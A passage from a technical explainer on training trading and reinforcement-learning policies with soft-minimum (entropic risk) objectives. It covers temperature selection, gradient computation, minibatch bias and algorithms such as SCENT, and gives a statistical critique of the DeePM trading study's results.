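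A more common method is to train at several temperatures and compare the policies on held-back data. This tests performance on new data, which is what matters, but the result depends on the validation score. An average score includes the average performance lost through robust training but misses most of the improvement in the worst periods. Selecting between A and B by average score would favour A, and therefore a temperature above 2.3. A calm validation period makes this worse because it has no bad periods in which the protection would help. Average validation performance can still favour a lower temperature if robust training also reduces overfitting, but it's a poor way to choose the amount of protection.

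Policies trained at different temperatures should all be scored by the same measure, such as the soft-minimum at one fixed temperature. Scoring each policy by the soft-minimum at its own training temperature favours high temperatures, even if the policies are identical, because the soft-minimum never falls as τ rises.

A worst-case measure requires many validation windows, however. Wood and colleagues hold back 10% of the history for validation, which is eight quarters of a 20-year history. A policy that fails in one quarter out of ten has a 43% chance of showing no failure in eight. Sadana and colleagues found that choosing settings by cross-validation, which holds back each part of the data in turn, led to significantly higher risk on new data unless they corrected the validation scores for this kind of optimistic bias.

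Li and colleagues use a more balanced rule for several of their tilted-loss experiments. They try tilts from 0.1 to 200 (temperatures from 10 down to 0.005) and, among those that don't reduce average validation performance, pick the one with the most even performance. Because the rule excludes any tilt that lowers the average, it is better suited to cases where ordinary training has missed a better policy than to cases with a real trade-off, such as A and B. A trainer could adapt it by deciding in advance how much average performance to give up.

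A schedule changes τ during training, usually starting high and ending low. Starting high makes sense because early scores partly reflect the network's random starting parameters, so there is little reason to concentrate on whichever window happens to start badly. In one image-classification experiment, Li and colleagues raised the tilt across groups steadily from 0 to 3, which lowers the temperature from infinity to one third. The choice of final temperature still needs its own justification.

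A few dozen noisy quarters are too little data to choose τ precisely by validation. A reasonable approach is to calculate the noise floor, choose a temperature well above it that gives an acceptable effective number of windows, and use validation only to reject values that clearly do harm. With simulated environments or large groups of examples, one can rely much more on validation to choose τ.

### Results at different temperatures

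Li and colleagues' experiments cover a 2,000-fold range of temperatures and show what happens as the adversary gets stronger, though they don't include market windows.

The clearest comparison uses the HIV-1 dataset, which has 6,590 examples in two classes, one about four times as common as the other. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, logistic regression, on 80% of the examples. They used another 10% for validation and 10% for testing, repeated this with five random splits and applied the tilt to the two classes. Test accuracy was as follows:

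| Training method | Rare class | Common class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.2% | 96.6% | 93.4% |
| Tilted, τ = 10 | 84.0% | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Tilted, τ = 0.02 | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.4% |
| Ordinary, with a different decision threshold | 91.6% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The mild tilt made little difference, and its gain of 1.8 percentage points on the rare class is not much larger than the standard errors of about one point. The strong tilt gained 9.5 points on the rare class and lost 4.1 on the common one. But changing the ordinary classifier's decision threshold, without a new objective, achieved almost the same accuracy on the rare class, with overall accuracy 0.7 points lower than the strong tilt's.

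The strong tilt was more useful when Li and colleagues removed rare examples until the common class was twenty times as large as the rare one. At τ = 0.02, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 83.6% on the rare class and from 88.8% to 92.1% overall. The tilt selected by validation was 0.1 for the original data and 50 for the more unbalanced data, so the best temperature can change by a factor of 500 even within one dataset.

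In another experiment, Li and colleagues used principal component analysis to compress the records of 30,000 credit customers into a few numbers each. They split the customers into two groups by education, with 24,629 in the larger one. Each group's loss was its reconstruction error minus the lowest error achievable for that group alone, a form of regret. At τ = 0.005 the two losses were almost identical, matching the result of a method that minimises the larger loss. At τ = 0.1 the gap narrowed less. No temperature was best for both groups, so they reported results for several instead of choosing one.

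An intermediate temperature performed better than either extreme in an experiment on learning to adapt. The experiment used 5,000 training tasks to find a starting point from which a model could learn a new sine wave from a few examples.

| Training method | Mean test error | Error on the worst 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average over tasks | 1.23 | 5.16 |
| Worst case over tasks | 1.25 | 4.85 |
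| Tilted, τ = 0.5 | 1.14 | 4.29 |

The worst-case method performed worse even on the hardest tasks, which it was designed to improve. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of solving a worst-case problem with so many tasks. The experiment therefore supports the soft-minimum partly because the soft-minimum is easier to optimise.

A very mild tilt had a surprisingly large effect on a vehicle-classification task with data from 23 sensors. At τ = 10, accuracy on the worst tenth of the sensors rose from 42.1% to 70.7%, while average accuracy stayed at 85.3%. At that temperature, a sensor gets only 10% more weight than one whose loss is one point lower. Either the losses differed by many points or something besides the reweighting contributed.

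The lowest temperatures in these experiments are not a guide for quarterly Sharpe ratios, because the losses have different units and an average over a thousand or more examples contains little noise. Emphasising large losses can also backfire when the data are faulty. In Li and colleagues' simulations of linear regression with randomly corrupted points, models trained with positive tilts fitted the corrupted points. A wrong price in one quarter could mislead a trading policy in the same way.

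### What theory says about large tilts

Generalisation bounds limit how far performance on training data can differ from performance on new data. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for tilted losses that contain the factor exp(|γ|κ), where γ is the tilt and κ limits the typical size of the losses. If κ is 3, this factor is about 20 for a tilt of size 1 and about 3.3 million for a tilt of size 5. With a factor that large, the bound is useful only if the dataset is enormous.

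These results are for negative tilts, which give large losses less weight, whereas the soft-minimum corresponds to a positive tilt. They also concern the ordinary average loss on new data. The tilt adds bias when that average is the target, and Aminian and colleagues get their best guaranteed rate by shrinking it towards zero as the sample grows. That rule doesn't suit someone with the different aim of protecting against bad windows.

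*Quantum Learning with Tunable Loss Functions* (2025) gives a bound for positive tilts, but only when the tilt is small and the losses are between 0 and 1. For such losses, a tilt of 0.1 raises the objective above the plain average by at most 0.0125, so the bound covers cases where tilted training is almost the same as ordinary training.

A similar exponential does appear for larger positive tilts. If the true scores span a range R, one window's exponential can be exp(R/τ) times another's, and standard bounds on the error of their average grow with that ratio. For a range of 3 points, the ratio is 20 at τ = 1 and 3.3 million at τ = 0.2. These bounds allow for the worst possible distribution of scores, and Li and colleagues' strong tilts worked well on large groups, so the bounds don't rule out low temperatures in general. But they are another reason to avoid low temperatures when the only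 evidence about bad conditions is a handful of quarters.

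## Computing the gradient and training the policy

Training on the soft-minimum takes only a few more lines of code than training on a pooled score. It becomes harder when the windows do not all fit in memory or when the trainer cannot differentiate the score.

### One training step

For a trading policy, the whole procedure is:

```
repeat until the validation score stops improving:
    for each window i from 1 to n:
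        run the policy through window i
        record its daily returns, net of costs
        p[i] = Sharpe ratio of those returns
    pooled = Sharpe ratio of all recorded returns together
    m = lowest p[i]
    for each window i:
        e[i] = exp(-(p[i] - m) / τ)
    for each window i:
        q[i] = e[i] / (sum of all e)      # held constant below
    objective = pooled + λ × (sum of q[i] × p[i])
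    find the gradient of the objective by backpropagation
    move the policy's parameters a small step uphill
```

Backpropagation, the standard way to differentiate a neural network, works backwards from the objective through the returns and positions to the parameters. The weighted sum in the objective has the same gradient as the soft-minimum but a different value, so tracking the soft-minimum during training requires computing m − τ ln(average of e).

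Subtracting m prevents numerical overflow. At τ = 0.005, the lowest temperature that Li and colleagues tried, policy A's score of −0.5 gives exp(100), or about 3 × 10⁴³. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot hold numbers above about 3 × 10³⁸, so the program would record infinity and the weights would become meaningless. After the subtraction, the largest exponential is always exp(0) = 1, and the others may harmlessly round down to zero. The subtraction doesn't change the weights because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

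The multiplier λ also controls how conservative the objective is. Wood and colleagues set τ to 0.2 and λ to 0.1. Suppose each policy's volatility is the same in every window, so that the pooled scores of A and B are 1.0 and 0.8. Their soft-minimums at τ = 0.2 are −0.22 and 0.70. With λ = 0.1, the combined objective is still higher for A, at 0.98 against 0.87 for B. B scores higher only if λ is above about 0.22.

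A small λ also limits the damage from a temperature that is too low. DeePM's gradient formulas use annualised Sharpe ratios, and for quarterly windows a τ of 0.2 is far below the noise floor of 0.7 to 0.8 calculated earlier. One unlucky quarter could therefore receive nearly all the adversarial weight. But with 64 quarters and λ = 0.1, that quarter would supply only about a tenth of the combined gradient.

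Wood and colleagues stop training when a smoothed validation Sharpe ratio has not improved for 50 iterations, and they use the same measure to pick the best 25 of 100 trained networks. Neither choice uses the soft-minimum, so the selection can favour networks that do well on average over those that do well in bad windows.

### Small batches weaken the objective

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every run in memory, which can be too much for one graphics processor. The usual solution in machine learning is to compute each training step on a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. This works for a plain average, because the average over many minibatches equals the average over all the data. The soft-minimum takes the logarithm of an average, so averaging it over minibatches generally doesn't give its value over all the data.

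Suppose a program takes the soft-minimum within small groups of windows and averages the results over all possible groups. At τ = 1:

| Windows per group | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 4 (all) | 0.52 | 0.78 |

With groups of one, the soft-minimum is the mean and the adversary has no effect. Group size can also reverse the choice between A and B. At τ = 2, the full soft-minimum favours B, by 0.79 to 0.76, but groups of two favour A, by 0.86 to 0.79. Halving the group size to save memory therefore makes the policy less cautious, even if τ stays the same.

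Small groups also cap the weight of any one window. With groups of k windows out of n, each window appears in a share k/n of the groups, so its average weight cannot exceed k/n. For policy A at τ = 1, groups of two cut the weight on window 4 from 0.69 to 0.44. The cap can help when scores are noisy, because it stops one unlucky quarter from dominating, much as CVaR does. But the trainer should choose the group size deliberately and report it along with τ.

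The main formula in the DeePM paper takes the soft-minimum over all the windows in a batch. The appendix instead splits the batch into groups, computes the weights within each group and averages over the groups. The paper's table of settings lists a batch size of 64 but no group size, so a policy trained with the same τ = 0.2 could be noticeably more or less cautious than the paper's.

The bias shrinks as the batch grows, so one remedy is to enlarge the batch during training. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) does this for entropic risk in a portfolio problem, adding one sample per step, from one at the first to 500 at the last. The total of about 125,000 samples is practical with a simulator that can generate new data, but a market history has only a few dozen quarters. With so few, using all of them at every step is better.

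### An exact gradient in two passes

Wood and colleagues found a way to use a large batch without holding it all in memory. In the first pass, the program runs the policy on a few windows at a time without storing the intermediate results. It keeps only the sum of the returns and the sum of their squares, for each window and for the whole batch. Those sums are enough to calculate every Sharpe ratio and every adversarial weight.

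In the second pass, the program runs the same windows again, this time storing what backpropagation needs. It already knows how much each day's return matters to the objective, so it can process a few windows, add their contribution to the gradient and clear the memory. For a window of L days with mean return μ and standard deviation σ, the derivative of the annualised Sharpe ratio with respect to the return rₜ on day t is

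∂p/∂rₜ = (√252 / Lσ) × [1 − μ(rₜ − μ)/σ²]

The program multiplies this by λqᵢ, adds the matching derivative of the pooled ratio and passes the total back through the network. The result equals the gradient from processing the whole batch at once, but the program must run the policy one extra time at every step.

The two passes must produce identical returns, which requires four things:

- No layer of the network may mix information between windows in a batch, as batch normalisation does.
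- No layer may update stored statistics while it runs.
- Both passes must use the same windows, in the same order and the same groups.
- Random layers must repeat the same random choices. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of the network during training, so the program has to reset the random seed before each pass.

The method is exact only for the batch and groups it uses. The bias described above remains if the batch covers only part of the history or the groups are small.

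Using Sharpe ratios in a worst-case objective also makes training favour wider swings in losing windows, because higher volatility brings a negative ratio closer to zero. In the formula, μ is negative in these windows, so the bracket is above 1 on better-than-average days and below 1 on worse ones. The effect is small at a Sharpe ratio of −1, where the bracket is 1.06 for a day one standard deviation above average. At −4 it is 1.25, and the adversary puts most of its weight on windows like that.

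### Running estimates and SCENT

With thousands of environments or millions of examples, even two passes over everything would be too slow. A sampled window should have a weight of exp(−p/τ) divided by the average exponential over all windows. That average changes gradually as the policy changes, so the program can keep a running estimate u and update it with each sampled window:

u ← (1 − a)u + a exp(−p/τ)

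Here a is a number between 0 and 1. The program then trains on the sampled window with weight exp(−p/τ)/u. For policy A at τ = 1, the true average of exp(−p/τ) is 0.594. If u equals this average, window 4 gets a weight of 2.78 each time it is sampled and window 1 gets 0.23. Each is sampled a quarter of the time, so their average weights are 0.69 and 0.06, which are the correct adversarial weights. If a = 1, every window gets a weight of 1 and the program trains on the mean.

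This method is an example of compositional optimisation, which deals with functions of averages. Its weakness is that u partly reflects older versions of the policy. A small a makes u smoother but more out of date.

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Aware Efficient Algorithm for Compositional Entropic Risk Minimization*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, improve on the fixed rate. They start from an identity that dates from the 1980s. For any positive number X,

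ln X = minimum over ν of [X exp(−ν) + ν − 1]

If X is the average exponential, the expression in brackets is an average over windows, so one sampled window gives an unbiased gradient estimate. The program must also adjust a number, ν, whose best value is ln X, but ordinary gradient steps on ν are unstable. For example, at τ = 0.2, a window that scores one point below the level implied by ν gives a derivative with respect to ν of about −147.

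Their algorithm, SCENT, adjusts its step for the steepness of the exponential. In terms of u = exp(ν), the step is again a running average, with rate a = cu/(1 + cu), where c is a step size. The rate is low when u is low, so a single terrible window can't push u up too far at once. When u is too high, which gives every window too little weight, the rate is also high and u comes down quickly. An infinite c gives the plain minibatch method.

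Wei and colleagues compared the methods on linear regression, with entropic risk over individual examples and batches of 100. The table gives the value of the full objective after training, where lower is better.

| | Housing, τ = 0.2 | Housing, τ = 1 | Housing, τ = 5 | Abalone, τ = 0.2 | Abalone, τ = 1 | Abalone, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain minibatch | 7.94 | 3.18 | 0.743 | 18.97 | 11.31 | 0.970 |
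| Running average, fixed rate | 5.18 | 2.07 | 0.738 | 10.48 | 5.63 | 0.957 |
| SCENT | 4.74 | 2.00 | 0.737 | 13.66 | 5.19 | 0.957 |

At τ = 5 the choice of method hardly matters. At lower temperatures the plain minibatch does much worse, even with 100 examples per batch. SCENT is usually best, but on the abalone data at τ = 0.2 the simpler running average clearly beats it. SCENT also takes more tuning. Before choosing its step size for these experiments, Wei and colleagues ran the simpler method to see where ν settled.

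They also prove that for convex problems with bounded scores and a fixed temperature, SCENT's error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many steps, whereas earlier theory for the running average implied sixteen times as many. Estimating u gets harder as the ratio κ rises, and they show that a family of algorithms cannot avoid this. κ is the average squared exponential divided by the square of the average exponential. For n windows it equals n divided by the effective number of windows, so a low temperature slows training as well as concentrating it on fewer windows. None of these guarantees extends to neural networks.

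### Updating the weights step by step

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019 for classifiers, stores a weight for each group of examples instead of recalculating the weights from scratch. After measuring a group's loss, the program updates that group's weight,

qᵢ ← qᵢ × exp(η × lossᵢ)

and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then trains on the group's loss multiplied by its weight. The step size η controls how fast the weights move.

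This resembles a soft-minimum without a fixed temperature. If the losses stayed constant, the weights after T updates per group would be proportional to exp(ηT × lossᵢ), which are the adversarial weights for τ = 1/(ηT). With η = 0.01, the implied temperature would be 1 after 100 updates and 0.1 after 1,000, so the method would approach the hard worst case. In practice, training the model on these weights changes the losses, so the weights keep shifting between groups.

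Adding the KL penalty to the adversary's objective produces a true soft-minimum. The update becomes

qᵢ ← qᵢ^(1−ητ) × exp(η × lossᵢ)

which pulls the weights slightly back towards equality each time. With constant losses, they settle at the adversarial weights for temperature τ.

Stored weights average a group's loss over many minibatches, which smooths out the noise from sampling different examples. They don't smooth out luck in a market quarter, because the quarter contains the same 63 days every time the program uses it.

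### Policies that learn by trial and error

A trading policy earns its position multiplied by a known price change, so the training program can differentiate the policy's score directly. A robot's reward depends on friction, collisions and other physical effects that the program often cannot differentiate. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the policy choose actions at random and then making the actions that worked well more probable.

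Let R be the total reward in one episode, such as one attempt at crossing a terrain. The soft-minimum over episodes is −τ ln E[exp(−R/τ)]. The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's probabilities for each new state and the policy's probabilities π for each action. Only the policy's probabilities depend on its parameters, so the gradient of the episode's log-probability is

G = Σ ∇ ln π(actionₜ | stateₜ)

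The gradient of any probability P is P∇ ln P. Applying this to every possible episode gives

∇E[exp(−R/τ)] = E[exp(−R/τ) G]

By the chain rule, the gradient of the soft-minimum is −τE[wG], where w = exp(−R/τ)/E[exp(−R/τ)] is the episode's adversarial weight relative to an equal weight. Probabilities always sum to one, so the average of G is zero, and adding τE[G] changes nothing:

∇(soft-minimum) = E[τ(1 − w) G]

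The ordinary policy gradient uses R − E[R] as the multiplier instead of τ(1 − w), and the two converge at high temperatures. At low temperatures, a good episode's multiplier is at most τ, while a bad episode's can be hugely negative.

The variance of this multiplier shows how much noisier the gradient gets. If R is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the variance of w is exp(s²/τ²) − 1, which gives:

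| Temperature | Variance of the multiplier, relative to the ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|
| 2s | 1.1 |
| s | 1.7 |
| s/2 | 13 |
| s/3 | 900 |

Lowering τ from s to s/3 would require roughly 500 times as many episodes to estimate the gradient as precisely. With fewer episodes, most batches contain none of the rare disasters that dominate the average, and the few batches that contain one produce very large steps. Estimating the denominator of w from the same episodes also brings back the minibatch bias.

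In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) try to avoid exponentiating the total reward of whole episodes. They train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, so the policy can learn from single steps. Earlier critics predicted the exponential of the reward, which causes numerical problems. For example, at τ = 1, a total reward of 200 becomes exp(−200), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. When Granados and Pacheco trained such a critic on a pole-balancing task, its predictions and gradients almost vanished in the risk-averse settings.

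Their critic stores the logarithm instead, and they rescale and clip its gradient within each batch. It then learned optimal policies in all four settings they tried, two risk-averse and two risk-seeking, while the older critic did so in only one. The practical algorithm only approximates the true gradient, and their proof that it improves the policy covers policies stored as a table, not neural networks. Clipping may also reduce the influence of the worst outcomes, which would make the policy less cautious than its temperature implies.

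When the aim is to do well in every environment, the trainer can avoid much of this variance by averaging rewards before exponentiating. If pᵢ is the average reward over many episodes in environment i, the gradient is still Σ qᵢ∇pᵢ, and each ∇pᵢ is an ordinary policy gradient. Averaging sixteen episodes per environment cuts the noise in each score to a quarter. Exponentiating single episodes also penalises bad luck within an environment.

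Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020), in *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization*, draw several models of an uncertain environment and average the reward within each before taking the soft-minimum over models. They maximise the overall average while using a multiplier λ to keep the soft-minimum above a threshold. With risk aversion 1/τ, the gradient for each model should carry the factor 1 + (λ/τ) exp(−pᵢ/τ). Their formula has a minus sign instead of the plus, which for positive λ would train the policy to do worse in its worst models, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign. They report very high variance for their basic algorithm and add a critic to reduce it, but they do not analyse whether either version converges.

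### Risk over an episode or at every step

Many reinforcement-learning problems discount the future, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1. This creates two versions of entropic risk. The whole-episode version applies the soft-minimum once, to the discounted total. The recursive version applies it at every step:

value of a state = reward now + γ × soft-minimum of the next state's value

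Without discounting, the whole-episode and recursive versions are identical, because the exponential of a sum is a product and the calculation splits into steps. With discounting, the whole-episode version in effect applies a temperature of τ/γᵗ to rewards t steps ahead. At γ = 0.9, that is 2.9τ ten steps ahead, so distant risks have less influence on the policy, and a plan that was optimal at first may stop being optimal as they get closer. The recursive version keeps the same temperature throughout, and its best policy depends only on the current state.

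Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, note that the whole-episode version is often easier to interpret but can allow a policy to enter dangerous states as long as the total risk is acceptable. The recursive version discourages this at every step and can be too conservative, but it better suits a robot that must never enter certain states. Both versions differ from a soft-minimum over windows, which does not account for risk inside a window.

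Mortensen and Talebi also studied how much data the recursive version needs. They assumed finitely many states, rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that can start from any state. Their horizon H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. They proved that in the worst case any algorithm needs an amount of data proportional to τ² exp(H/τ), and that their own algorithm needs at most an amount that grows with exp(2H/τ). Ordinary reinforcement learning in the same setting needs an amount proportional to H³.

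With a horizon H of 10, lowering τ from 2 to 1 multiplies the minimum number of examples the learner needs by 37. Doubling the horizon at τ = 2 multiplies it by about 150. The number grows this fast because a soft-minimum can be sensitive to a failure whose probability is only about exp(−H/τ), and the learner cannot account for such a failure until it has seen enough examples.

Three more papers from 2026 filled in the picture:

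- Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, studied episodes of fixed length that the learner must play from the start. They found nearly matching upper and lower bounds that grow with exp(G/τ), where G is the largest total reward possible in an episode.
- Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, improved the upper bound for the simulator setting from exp(2H/τ) to exp(H/τ). Only a gap that is polynomial in the horizon remains.
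- Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, found the same exponential growth for a learner that has only a fixed dataset. The amount needed also depends on how well the data cover the situations that the best policy would encounter.

The fixed-dataset result is the closest to training on market history, but it assumes independent samples, which successive market days are not. All these lower bounds are for problems constructed to be hard, so a typical task may need far less data. They still give a useful rule for choosing τ in reinforcement learning, which is to compare it with the total reward an episode can earn. If that total can reach 1,000 points, τ = 1 is extremely cautious and τ = 500 is moderate.

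### Training on EVaR

To train on EVaR with a KL budget C, the program minimises entropic risk plus τC over both the policy and τ. The derivative with respect to τ, which is C minus the KL divergence of the current weights, leads to two extra lines in the training loop:

```
KL = sum of q[i] × ln(n × q[i])
ln τ = ln τ - (step size) × (C - KL)
```

If the weights use less than the budget, τ falls and the adversary puts more weight on the worst windows. If they use more, τ rises. Updating ln τ instead of τ keeps the temperature positive. With a few dozen windows, bisection can find the τ that meets the budget at every step from the scores alone, so τ needs no step size of its own.

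τ falls towards zero in two situations. The first is when the KL budget is at least ln n, where EVaR equals the worst loss. The second is when a program measures KL within small groups, because the weights in a group of k windows cannot have a KL divergence above ln k. For groups of eight, this limit is 2.1 nats, below the 3.0 nats that correspond to α = 0.95, so the program would keep lowering τ indefinitely, even with hundreds of windows in total. Setting a minimum temperature prevents this.

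Wei and colleagues learned the temperature τ in a similar way when they trained a network to match images with captions. Their objective included a term proportional to τ, which acts as a KL budget averaged over the images and captions. Their method, SCENT, matched or slightly outperformed the best existing method, so learning τ can work in large-scale training. But their convergence theorem covers only a fixed temperature.

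*Risk‑Seeking Reinforcement Learning via Multi‑Timescale EVaR Optimization* (Ganguly, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that updates different quantities at different speeds, so that the faster ones can settle while the slower ones barely move. The paper analyses where the algorithm ends up after an unlimited number of updates, which doesn't show how long training takes. The algorithm also trains policies to seek the highest returns instead of guarding against the lowest, so its good results are not evidence of protection in bad periods. A trainer who wants that protection can avoid changing the temperature during training by using the search over fixed temperatures described earlier.

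## Evidence from trading policies

DeePM gives the most direct evidence on the soft-minimum in trading, because Wood and colleagues trained the same network with and without it. Other studies of trading and hedging use related objectives, so they test the broader idea of training for bad periods rather than the soft-minimum itself.

### DeePM with and without the soft-minimum

DeePM trades 50 futures and currency contracts using only their daily closing prices. Wood and colleagues retrained the policy every five years on all the data from 1990 up to that point, then tested it on the years that followed. Together, the test periods run from 2010 to the end of 2025. The training objective was the pooled Sharpe ratio plus λ times the soft-minimum of the Sharpe ratios in 63-day windows. Estimated trading costs ranged from 0.0025% for the most liquid contracts to 0.15% for orange juice.

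For each version, they trained many networks from different random starts and averaged the positions of the networks with the best validation Sharpe ratios. They rescaled every test record to a volatility of 10% a year, so the drawdowns below (the largest falls from a peak) are comparable.

| Version | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after costs | Largest drawdown | Average holding period |
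|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DeePM | 1.29 | 0.93 | 16.0% | 7.1 days |
| τ = 1 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 15.5% | 6.9 days |
| τ = 0.05 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 16.7% | 8.1 days |
| No soft-minimum | 0.79 | 0.68 | 13.0% | 18.4 days |
| Full costs in training | 0.81 | 0.70 | 16.4% | 19.0 days |
| Passive portfolio | 0.50 | 0.50 | 27.1% | – |

Removing the soft-minimum lowered the Sharpe ratio after costs from 0.93 to 0.68. The soft-minimum improved the average over 16 years, but the largest drawdown was smaller without it. This is the opposite of what a worst-case objective should do in a trade-off like the one between policies A and B, where it should lower the average and improve the worst periods. If the higher average is real, pooled training must have missed a better policy or fitted more noise. Wood and colleagues report that the soft-minimum made training more stable and narrowed the gap between training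 and validation results.

The soft-minimum also accounts for most of DeePM's lead over the Momentum Transformer, an earlier network that resembles the part of DeePM that processes each contract's price history. The Momentum Transformer scored 0.66 with the same cost setting, and the published settings list no soft-minimum for it. DeePM without the soft-minimum scored 0.68, so its other additions, including a map of economic links between contracts, gave it almost no advantage by themselves, though they may help in combination with the soft-minimum.

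### How much of the difference could be luck

Over 16 years, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.25. The difference between two versions is more precise than that if their returns move together, because they share much of the same luck. With a correlation of ρ between their returns,

standard error of the difference ≈ 0.25 × √(2(1 − ρ))

This can be checked against the one comparison for which Wood and colleagues give a correlation. DeePM beat the passive portfolio by 0.43, and the correlation between the two was 0.52, so the gap is 1.8 standard errors by the formula. Their own test, which allows for dependence between days, gives 1.85.

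The paper does not report correlations between versions of DeePM, so the next table shows each gap in standard errors under several assumed correlations. A gap of about two standard errors or more would be hard to attribute to luck.

| Correlation between versions | Standard error of the difference | Standard against no soft-minimum (0.25) | Standard against τ = 0.05 (0.10) | Standard against τ = 1 (0.08) |
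|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The gap of 0.25 passes the usual significance threshold only if the correlation is above 0.87. That seems high when one policy holds its positions more than twice as long as the other. At a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.06 to 0.56. The soft-minimum probably helped, but by how much is very uncertain.

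The differences between temperatures are much weaker evidence. Wood and colleagues conclude that the adversary needs careful calibration, because τ = 0.05 overfits to the single worst window and τ = 1 does too little about bad windows. But the correlations would have to be about 0.98 or higher to rule out luck as the cause of these differences. The results are equally consistent with the temperature hardly mattering between 0.05 and 1.

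The comparisons also call for caution because they all use the "best-performing" specification as their baseline. Wood and colleagues tried twelve changes to its network, objective or training costs, and all twelve lowered the Sharpe ratio. Eight of the results fell between 0.79 and 0.87, including those for changes to the temperature, the map of economic links and the order of two layers. Each component may really add about a tenth of a point. But the same pattern would appear if the baseline had scored a little high by chance, and every comparison would then exaggerate the effect of the change. The version without the soft-minimum is only 0.15 below the average of those eight results, which is 0.83.

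The choice of networks matters about as much as the temperature. Averaging all 50 networks instead of the better half reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.93 to 0.86.

### Does the soft-minimum keep the policy active?

Wood and colleagues explain the result with what they call an "inertia trap". A network can raise its Sharpe ratio by earning more or by reducing volatility, and they argue that training on the pooled ratio alone tends to get stuck on reducing volatility. The policy then trades slowly to save costs and behaves much like a passive portfolio. They say the soft-minimum forces it to trade actively to maintain its performance in bad windows.

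Without the soft-minimum, costs reduced the policy's Sharpe ratio by only 0.11, compared with 0.36 for the standard version. But its Sharpe ratio before costs was 0.50 lower, so the savings did not make up for the opportunities it missed. It was also more correlated with the passive portfolio (0.62 against 0.52).

Two other results suggest that the soft-minimum is neither enough to prevent inactivity nor always needed. The version trained with full costs included the soft-minimum, yet it held positions for 19.0 days and scored 0.70, almost the same as the version without the soft-minimum. The Momentum Transformer had no soft-minimum and held positions for only 5.0 days. It differs from DeePM in other ways, so this is weaker evidence, but it shows that a network can train on Sharpe ratios and costs without becoming inactive.

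The standard version of DeePM charges the policy half the estimated costs during training. One test would be to remove the soft-minimum and charge a quarter of the estimated costs instead. If the policy then held positions for about a week and scored around 0.9, the soft-minimum's main contribution would have been to offset a cost setting that discouraged trading too strongly. Wood and colleagues did not run this test, because they varied the training costs only with the soft-minimum in place.

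The soft-minimum could also encourage activity for a reason unrelated to protection. The gradient formula showed that training on windows with a negative Sharpe ratio favours wider swings in returns. In the worst windows, this would discourage a policy from settling into low volatility.

Inactivity doesn't fully explain the smaller drawdown of 13.0% either, though Wood and colleagues treat it as a sign of inertia rather than robustness. They rescaled every record to the same volatility, so smaller positions cannot be the reason. At equal volatility, the policy with the lower Sharpe ratio should normally have the deeper drawdown. A largest drawdown is a single episode, and this one may have been small by luck, but it provides no evidence that the soft-minimum protected DeePM in its worst period.

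### Comparisons missing from the DeePM study

A more direct test would compare the two versions' worst quarters in the test period, because those are what the soft-minimum is meant to improve. Wood and colleagues do not report this comparison. They say the soft-minimum let DeePM stay profitable through the market changes after 2020, but their table for 2020 to 2025 has no row for the version without it. The standard version scored 0.79 in those years, with a standard error of about 0.43.

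The study also has no version trained on the plain mean of the window Sharpe ratios. Adding the soft-minimum both scores the windows separately and gives the worst ones more weight, and scoring them separately could help by itself. For example, it stops a few volatile quarters from dominating the pooled standard deviation.

A temperature of τ = 1 is a poor substitute for this missing version, although Wood and colleagues describe it as closer to a simple average. At that temperature, luck alone can give one of 64 quarters about 30% of the weight. A temperature of 20 would be a much better test, because one standard error of bad luck would raise a quarter's weight by only about 10%.

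To illustrate the adversary, they simulated windows of which 85% came from a normal regime, with an average Sharpe ratio of 1.0, and 15% from a crisis regime, with an average of −2.0. The adversary's reweighting lowered the overall average from 0.55 to −4.37. This is more than two points below the crisis average, so the adversary was concentrating weight on the worst crisis windows, not just on crisis windows in general.

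The paper also reports conflicting settings, which makes the result harder to reproduce. The description of the training procedure and the table of settings give τ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, while the results section gives τ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2 for the standard version. The adversary gives a quarter that falls one standard error below average by chance 22,000 times the weight of an average quarter at τ = 0.2, but only 55 times at τ = 0.5.

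If volatility were the same in every window, the second setting, like the first, would still rank policy A above policy B, with combined scores of 1.03 for A and 0.95 for B. DeePM's objective therefore trades away only a little average performance, which is another reason to read the study as evidence about finding a better policy on average.

### The worst years against the average year

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Strategy Optimization via Textual Gradient*, ran the comparison missing from the DeePM study. Their system, TradeGrad, searches for a trading program rather than training a neural network. A language model writes a program, reads its results on past data, compares it with earlier attempts and rewrites it. Each search can try up to 100 programs.

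The system scores a program separately in each calendar year. It converts the year's return and its largest drawdown to numbers R and D between 0 and 1, with higher numbers being better, and combines them:

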